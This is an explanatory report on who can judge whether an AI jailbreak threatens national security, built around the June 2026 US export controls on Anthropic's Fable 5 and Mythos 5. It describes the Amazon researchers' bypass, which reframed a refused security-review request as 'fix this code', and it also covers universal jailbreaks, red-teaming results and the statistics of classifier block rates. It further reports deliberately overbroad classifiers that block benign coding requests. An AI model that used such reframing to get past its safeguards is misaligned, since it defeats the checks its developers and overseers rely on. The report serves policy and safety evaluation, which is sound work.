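# Who is qualified to judge whether an AI jailbreak is a national security threat

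## What a jailbreak is and what has to be judged about it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains a response they should have blocked. The consequences depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent, according to Microsoft threat researchers cited in *Explained*, Sweta Kumari's primer for the newspaper *Business Standard*. For most of the short history of chatbots, the consequence was embarrassment. By 2026, according to their developers, some models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and governments had begun to ask which jailbreaks of such models threaten national security.

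The question became practical on June 12, 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and a related but less guarded model, Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

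### How developers guard a model

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, protect those models in several layers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. They add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They also limit access. For example, Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, while Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, went to the public with much heavier safeguards. Finally, they review past conversations for patterns of misuse and sometimes ban the users responsible.

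Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block more than the requests it considers dangerous. In a follow-up post of July 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first is prohibited use, such as building ransomware. The second is high-risk dual use, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which is daily work for both professional testers and criminals. The third is low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and the fourth is benign use, such as ordinary debugging. Anthropic wants to stop the prohibited and high-risk requests, but because classifiers make mistakes, it sets them to block many low-risk and some benign requests too. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Someone who gets past such a classifier may therefore have obtained only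 help that Anthropic considers harmless and had blocked as a precaution.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few kinds of forbidden request, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks many. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with frontier developers, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that an attacker can reuse to get accurate harmful information across the many exchanges a real project takes. A single toxic reply is a lapse by the model, but it doesn't give anyone a reusable technique.

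Usage of the term "universal jailbreak" varies. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body for frontier models, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, and some of the universal jailbreaks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from tests on biological misuse alone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a finer scale, with separate steps for techniques that work on many requests within one domain and those that work across several domains. An early jailbreak of ChatGPT got it to produce content on cyber offence, weapons and sex. A "universal jailbreak" in a headline may be that broad or may be confined to a single subject.

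### Why every model can be broken

Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. CNAS offers a theoretical reason. A model or classifier learns where to refuse from a finite set of examples, so it only approximates the boundary between requests to answer and requests to block. No approximation is right everywhere, and an attacker searches for the places where it is wrong. This argument makes it very likely that errors exist, but it does not show that an attacker can find them easily, and the evidence on that is mixed.

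Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. UK AI Security Institute staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but the effort varied greatly. Of two models released six months apart, the earlier took 10 minutes of expert time, using a weakness already public, while the later took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of its newest defences after 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, though narrow ones still turned up. Then a stronger method of attack appeared, and in April the institute broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak within six hours. These findings show that one good result guarantees little about the next model or method of attack, but they don't measure a decline in defences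 because they involve different companies' systems.

Passing a jailbreak test means only that the testers did not break the model with the budget they had. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the non-profit FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the two accounts do not reflect a dispute between rival testers.

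Every frontier model can be jailbroken on the day of its release, so the existence of a jailbreak does not help an official tell which models are national security threats. Treating one jailbreak as an emergency and another as a routine repair has to be justified by further facts about each.

### Five questions

Those facts fall under five questions, which call for different kinds of knowledge.

1. Does the technique work reliably?
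2. What does it give an attacker beyond existing tools?
3. Who could obtain it and use it?
4. Does that endanger national security?
5. What response is proportionate?

Reliability should be judged by people who know machine learning, and more specifically by people practised at breaking models. They have to reproduce the technique, try variants of it and count how often it succeeds. Even whether a bypass took place can be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Variants matter because a modest finding can lead to a more serious one. CNAS reports that UK AISI first broke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, then within days extended the technique to long tasks in which the model works through many steps.

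Such testing produces a rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of getting through at least once in twenty attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.057)^20, or about 69%, for Gemini 4 Neon and about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers close accounts, but the calculation shows why a test report should give the rate and not just say that a jailbreak worked. The people who can produce such a report work in the developers' safeguard teams, in small independent groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan, and in government testing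 bodies. The government bodies include UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

None of this shows whether the model's answer was useful. UK AI Security Institute researchers caution that compliance, as they measure it, may not indicate risk, because the measure does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A jailbreak's capability gain is what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and other public models already allow. Judging it requires knowledge of the technical domain, whether that is software security, chemistry or biology. The usual method is a baseline comparison, in which testers run the same task on other available models and tools. Someone must then read the outputs and recognise which are correct, which are commonplace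 and which would save an expert a month of work. Anthropic counts the gain as smaller if only a few of a model's many suggestions work and it takes an expert to pick them out, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

In an example from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic until it fails gives an attacker little, because criminals already sell that service. A machine-learning researcher could measure that jailbreak's success rate precisely without learning this. The field's standard tests don't provide this knowledge either. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test set for misuse relevant to national security, began from the observation that existing benchmarks often under-represent such topics. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the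 developers' industry body, frontier developers usually consult domain experts when they work out how an attacker might proceed.

The Fable 5 case shows how much domain knowledge can change the reading of a single result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws, said of the reported behaviour, "That is not a guardrail bypass," as quoted by CyberScoop. She argued that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and need a model that helps. Anthropic did consider the finding a bypass, though a minor one, because its classifiers should have blocked the request. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Moussouris was judging the value of the help, while Anthropic was describing what its classifiers had let through.

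Domain experts can also be unable to settle the matter when a test combines a model's output with information from elsewhere. In spring 2026 auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got past the safeguards of four leading AI platforms in under twelve hours each and obtained information that could help plan an attack. GAO judged the information viable, based partly on interviews with experts (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). But the auditors had also used outside sources and their own experience (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*), and OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. A viable plan is evidence that a model made the planner more capable only to the extent that the model supplied information the planner could not easily have found elsewhere.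 GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

Who could obtain and use a technique depends partly on the technique itself. Skilled prompters can judge how much practice it takes to reproduce. Anthropic treats this skill as separate from cyber expertise, because a jailbreak may produce output of great value to an attacker but be very hard to use, or be easy to use but produce output of little value. The answer also depends on who is looking for such techniques. Threat-intelligence analysts can judge that, because they track criminal and state hacking groups from inside security firms, developers and government agencies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Of the five answers, this one probably becomes outdated fastest, because a technique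 known only to one trusted laboratory is out of nearly everyone's reach until somebody posts it.

Whether any of this endangers national security depends on the adversary and the target. The same jailbreak might matter a good deal to a criminal gang but hardly at all to a foreign intelligence service that employs its own exploit writers. US export law takes a similar approach. One of the rules behind the June order, as the security firm HEAL Security describes it, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use". The government's letter named China and Russia among the countries of concern, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, which relays a Reuters report. Red-teamers do not know whether such a user wants the capability, lacks it now, or could reach the model. On cyber matters, the agency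 most likely to know is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. Lawyers must then judge what counts as an "unacceptable" risk, and past a certain point that judgement falls to whoever is accountable for the decision.

But intelligence about adversaries cannot replace answers to the earlier questions. If a public tool already does what the jailbroken model does, closing the jailbreak takes nothing away from an adversary, however hostile.

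Finally, proportion means weighing a harm against the losses caused by preventing it. CNAS lists increasingly severe responses: patching the one technique, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users who have verified their identity, and cutting off public access. A government can also leave the model alone and strengthen the systems an attacker would target. Each option burdens someone. Tighter classifiers block more honest programmers, and a shutdown takes the tool from defenders as well as attackers. Engineers can estimate these losses, but how much risk the public should accept to avoid them is a political question, and the procedure for deciding it is a legal one. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary from Centre Law Group, asks how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall, who decides and on what evidence, and what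 chance the company has to respond. According to the commentary, export law settled such points for chips and encryption decades ago but has barely begun to do so for AI models.

Hardly anyone is trained in all of this. Moussouris, who called the restrictions on Fable 5 "heavy handed", comes closer than most because she has worked on software flaws and given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States and dozens of other countries coordinate export controls. But this experience gives her neither intelligence on foreign military users nor the authority to decide what risk the public should bear. A commerce secretary has that authority and can ask for the intelligence, but must trust specialists on how reliably the technique works and how much capability it adds. Many of those specialists work for frontier developers, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds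 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer grading a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to grade it low.

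## The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after senior officials heard that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Most accounts of that day come from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic. They conflict on several points but agree that the decision followed a series of calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and members of the cabinet and White House staff. The contribution of the government's own testers is much harder to establish.

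### The quarrel over access to Mythos

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A dispute followed over who could use Mythos, the model class that includes Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 technology and financial firms to find and repair flaws in their own software, and later to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the company then showed the government a list of 111 further organisations, which the government approved, and afterwards disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

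Anthropic cut that firm off. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House told reporters it had first threatened export controls over this episode, while a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. That is a reason for some caution about the Post's story, which is anonymously sourced and makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

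The quarrel may have been one of the grounds for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the White House acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, some of the government's case concerned Anthropic's choice of customers, and no test of the jailbreak could have confirmed or refuted that part of the case.

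### The release on June 9

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the preceding weeks without finding a universal jailbreak. Some government testers had therefore examined the safeguards before anyone at Amazon reported a problem with them.

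Whether the government had agreed to the release is in dispute. A source close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had given notice several times and that nobody objected, and Anthropic later claimed explicit approval. Officials complained that it had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, apparently the one of June 2. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes that order as asking companies to provide new models to the government 30 days before general release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 seven days after President Trump signed the order. To give 30 days' notice from the signing, it would have had to postpone the launch, though it had been sharing the model with government testers before then.

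### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had its researchers test Fable 5 in the days after the launch. The fullest public description of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert whose verdict on it appears above. Anthropic sent her a copy and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and added new code with deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Fable 5 did, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

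Moussouris concluded that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. In her view, nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, so there was nothing to fix. But Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the technique to find flaws in somebody else's code.

Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, a detail that Moussouris's post does not mention. Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions may well refer to the same output. A script that checks a repair often works by attempting the attack that the repair should stop, so both "test" and "exploit" are fair names for it. An official who heard only the word "exploit" in a telephone call would have had little reason to suspect that the code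 might also be a routine test.

Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee on information systems, served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, and knows the work of finding and repairing flaws as well as anyone. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so no second reader could check her account. She also describes reading about the experiment, not repeating it. Her review is therefore good evidence about the value of the output, which she was asked to judge, but it provides little evidence about how reliably the technique works or what a persistent attacker might do with it.

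### From Thursday's call to Friday's order

Amazon told Anthropic of the finding promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government learned of it on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that cyberattacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

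Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. It does not name them or describe any evidence they provided. So the only technical work in the public account up to this point was Amazon's, which a chief executive had summarised for a treasury secretary.

Officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Politico named the participants, whose posts NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeat:

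- Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary
- Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary
- Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director
- Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, and so the head of BIS
- Will Scharf, White House Staff Secretary
- Richard Walters, White House Deputy Chief of Staff
- Walker Barrett, a White House policy aide

Some of the officials joined only parts of the discussions. Their posts cover finance, trade, cyber policy, export control and the running of the White House. None involves testing AI models, although Lutnick's department contains CAISI. President Trump personally authorised the restriction and asked Lutnick to coordinate the matter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026).

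Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and fell well short of a full jailbreak. According to Politico's account, as relayed by IAPP, the officials were "unmoved" because they believed that Amazon's findings gave them "proof". The findings did show that a bypass existed, but Amodei was disputing its importance, and a demonstration that Fable 5 had answered a blocked request could not settle that.

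At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The deadline passed, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for all users.

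### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology and former AI czar, gave the administration's account on the Saturday. He wrote that the government had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official went further and spoke of "recklessness" in an interview reported by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

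Anthropic had published its account the evening before. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already public vulnerabilities. It added that other public models could also find them without a bypass, and called the order a misunderstanding.

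The accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act are closer than their language suggests. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially said this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic dismissed the finding's importance and declined to withdraw a product within 90 minutes, but remained willing to discuss a repair. Officials who regarded the model as dangerous could easily have taken this response for a refusal to fix it.

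The White House and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company was warned. White House officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of appeals, and Fortune (2026) relays Politico's report that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic's side maintains that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be accurate if officials spent Friday morning asking for a voluntary withdrawal without calling the problem a national security threat. In either case, Anthropic had no written account of the concern to answer, and it said in its statement that even the final letter gave no specific details.

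The more important disagreement is about where the danger lay. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This answers the complaint that the government had singled out one developer, and it shows that officials were looking at the capability behind Fable 5's safeguards. If that capability is exceptional, even a small weakness in the safeguards is alarming, because nobody knows what the next variant of the jailbreak technique will let users do. The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that Fable 5 could pose risks grave enough to justify intervention if its safeguards are easy to jailbreak.

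Anthropic and Moussouris looked at the answers the bypass had actually produced. Some of Axios' sources said that Amazon had gained access to "portions" of Mythos. This is literally true of any bypass, since Fable and Mythos share an underlying system, but it does not mean that only Mythos could have given the answers Amazon obtained.

The government's argument needed evidence that the technique could be extended to more dangerous work, and nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report provides it. UK AISI's multi-step jailbreak of Fable 5, which Xander Davies described on launch day as "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", supports the officials' fear more than a request to fix faulty code does. It does not contradict Anthropic's statement that no tester had completed a universal jailbreak. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*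 could not establish whether the British result had influenced the order.

### What CAISI and the NSA contributed

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, saw no sign that experts at CAISI or the NSA had been involved in the decision. Other reporting complicates this but does not disprove it.

Transformer reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The article calls CAISI's role peripheral and says its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's test presumably covered the model in general and not Amazon's technique, which officials first heard about on the Thursday. It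 is unclear what CAISI concluded or whether anyone on the Friday calls asked. Brundage could be right that CAISI's experts had no part in deciding what to do, even if CAISI had tested Fable 5.

The reports about the NSA are less detailed but suggest it had a larger role. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the agency to check Amazon's findings and acted after the NSA concluded that someone could remove the guardrails. This second-hand account gives no method or success rate. The agency would have had about a day, which is enough time to reproduce a simple prompt but hardly enough to compare the results properly with those of other models or work out which foreign services might gain from them.

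Even if the account is accurate, the conclusion it reports shows only that the bypass worked, which does not distinguish Fable 5 from its competitors. No public report indicates that officials asked the agency to assess foreign adversaries, which is its area of expertise. The agency was also not a disinterested checker if it had already been lobbying for export controls, as the Post reported.

The clearest evidence that specialists discussed the matter with each other dates from after the order. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three senior members of Anthropic's technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday, June 15. Transformer reported that Fall was holding technical meetings with the company and administration officials that same day. By then both models had been offline for more than two days.

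### The open letter and the questions from Congress

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a protest letter from security professionals to Lutnick and Cairncross. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked them to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks in future. More than 60 experts and executives had signed by June 15, according to The Stack, and Kahn counted about 100 later that day, from companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos.

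The signatories argued that the technique had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that defenders would lose a good tool while adversaries kept improving theirs. They also claimed that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That claim is harder to accept, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective at such work than any other model, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first to complete both of the simulated networks on which UK AISI tests hacking ability. The letter is more persuasive on the narrower point that the behaviour in Amazon's report was commonplace.

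But almost none of the signatories could have read the report themselves. Moussouris, who signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read it. The number of signatories shows how widely people in the field considered the order excessive, but it adds very little independent evidence about the jailbreak.

Some of the criticism from Congress concerned procedure. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted, but he called for clear rules and consistent standards. On June 18 four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and requested answers by June 26. They asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind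 the order and to identify which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had taken part. They also asked whether the department had measured other models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been told the factual basis for the concern and given a chance to remedy it.

### How the government lifted the controls

The two sides took some time to agree on what would count as a repair. Sacks wrote that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved". Yet press accounts described officials as insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no frontier model has. According to Gadget Review, the Washington Examiner reported a more practical demand that Anthropic search for jailbreaks itself, patch them and report its findings to the government, because officials could not staff a permanent search across every commercial model. If the report is accurate, the officials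 who had overruled Anthropic's assessment of one jailbreak proposed to rely on the company to find others.

The first round of talks ended in an impasse on Tuesday, June 16. Meanwhile, the order was hampering some of the people best able to help. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, pointed out that UK AISI could not work with Anthropic on the model's weaknesses while the ban lasted. The order excluded foreign nationals, including most of the staff of UK AISI, a British government institute.

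By June 18, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reach terms. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts this group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first. That order makes sense if the government's main worry was who could use the models, since it could approve a list of organisations but could not vet the general public in the same way.

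Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the controls on both models ended on the evening of June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models. Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

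The technical evidence at this stage was better than anything the public record shows for June 12. Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and had run the same tasks on less capable models, which matched the results. It had also trained a new safeguard classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account against a CAISI report.

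The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company listed four:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to work alongside the evaluators.
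- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Anthropic describes these four as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own new proposals, so it is unclear how much the government gained by imposing the controls. None of them requires a model that nobody can jailbreak. They also don't specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may act again. Anthropic hoped to settle that with the severity framework it had begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

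Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not be fixed in any meaningful way and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique within about two weeks, which counts against her first claim. But it acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to an older model. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs.

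## Testing what a jailbreak makes possible

Most of the technical work on Amazon's finding took place after the export-control order. In a competent assessment, this work comes before anyone chooses a response. The assessment has six steps, similar to the sequence CNAS proposes for a standing government process.

| Step | Skill | Access and computing | Error if the tester skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
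| Obtain the full record | Reading prompts and code | The reporter's permission; almost no computing | Judging a summary, or a single alarming word |
| Reproduce the result | Practice at prompting models | The same model version with the same safeguards | Blaming the wrong model |
| Repeat it | Statistics and automated testing | Hundreds of runs, and an account that stays open | Taking a lucky success for a reliable technique |
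| Check the output | Expertise in the field concerned | A safe place to run code, or a laboratory | Counting confident nonsense as dangerous help |
| Compare with other models and tools | Engineering and expertise in the field | Rival models, with an equal computing budget for each | Taking a common ability for a new one |
| Estimate the time or skill saved | Experimental design | Human participants, for days or months | Assuming that a correct answer is a useful one |

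### The record and the model version

The record should contain the exact prompts, the complete outputs, the failed attempts and everything a person did by hand. In Amazon's experiment, the researchers took several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into test scripts. Anyone who saw only the finished scripts would have credited the model with the researchers' work.

Testers also have to agree on what counts as a success before they look at the outputs. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that the security vendor 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic might well reject many of the 11. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack.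 In the company's view, talking the model out of its refusals is not enough, because separate classifiers enforce the strongest protections. Amazon's finding did not meet that standard, yet Anthropic later classed it as a minor jailbreak. 0DIN's count is self-reported and hard to interpret without its definition of "worked", though the fall from 130 to 11 is informative if it used the same definition throughout.

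Reproducing a result on the right model was unusually difficult with Fable 5 because its classifiers either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A tester who doesn't notice the switch to Opus 4.8 may report a breach of Fable 5 when its safeguards had worked. Anthropic can presumably check its logs to see which model replied, but an outsider needs the company's help.

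The same problem affects the testing of repairs. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several changes, but the version it then gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI states in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It reports those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, and the card contains no outside confirmation that the changes stopped the institute's attack.

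### How many trials a success rate needs

The number of times a tester repeats a technique limits what anyone can claim about its success rate.

Anthropic stated that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it published the rate without the number of trials. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability that the classifier would block all of *n* attempts would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. If one attempt gets through, the tester needs about 475 trials. Twenty trials without a failure, which might look convincing in a demonstration, only show with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most about 14%.

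Even if a safeguard blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts, a persistent attacker has a good chance of getting through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 10%. "Over 99%" could describe a safeguard close to either rate, so officials who hear it should ask for the actual figure and the number of trials.

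These calculations again treat attempts as independent, which real attempts are not. Repeating one prompt three hundred times also reveals little about its variants. A more useful sample would consist of many variants, written by people who have not seen the examples used to train the classifier.

An answer that gets past the classifier may still be useless to an attacker. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may provide information too vague to help one. If only one in ten of the answers that got through were useful, the chance of getting a useful answer in 100 attempts would fall from 63% to about 10%. The classifier also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and demonstrate the same exploit. The block rate therefore hardly affects what an attacker can obtain with this technique, though it would matter a great deal for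 a technique that reached abilities Opus 4.8 lacks.

Hundreds of trials are affordable when each is a short exchange, but much less so when the model works through a long task. In its capability tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) for each attempt on a simulated computer network, and performance was still improving at that limit. Three hundred such attempts could use 30 billion tokens. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps repeating tests whose results are uncertain and stops repeating those whose estimates are precise or stable enough.

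Small samples can mislead even when the difference looks large. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The newer model is probably better, but ten attempts each are too few to show by how much.

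### How much depends on the tester

Safeguards that resist one group of attackers for months may fail against another within hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, gives the details of Anthropic's January result, in which 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a technique had to yield answers to all eight of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

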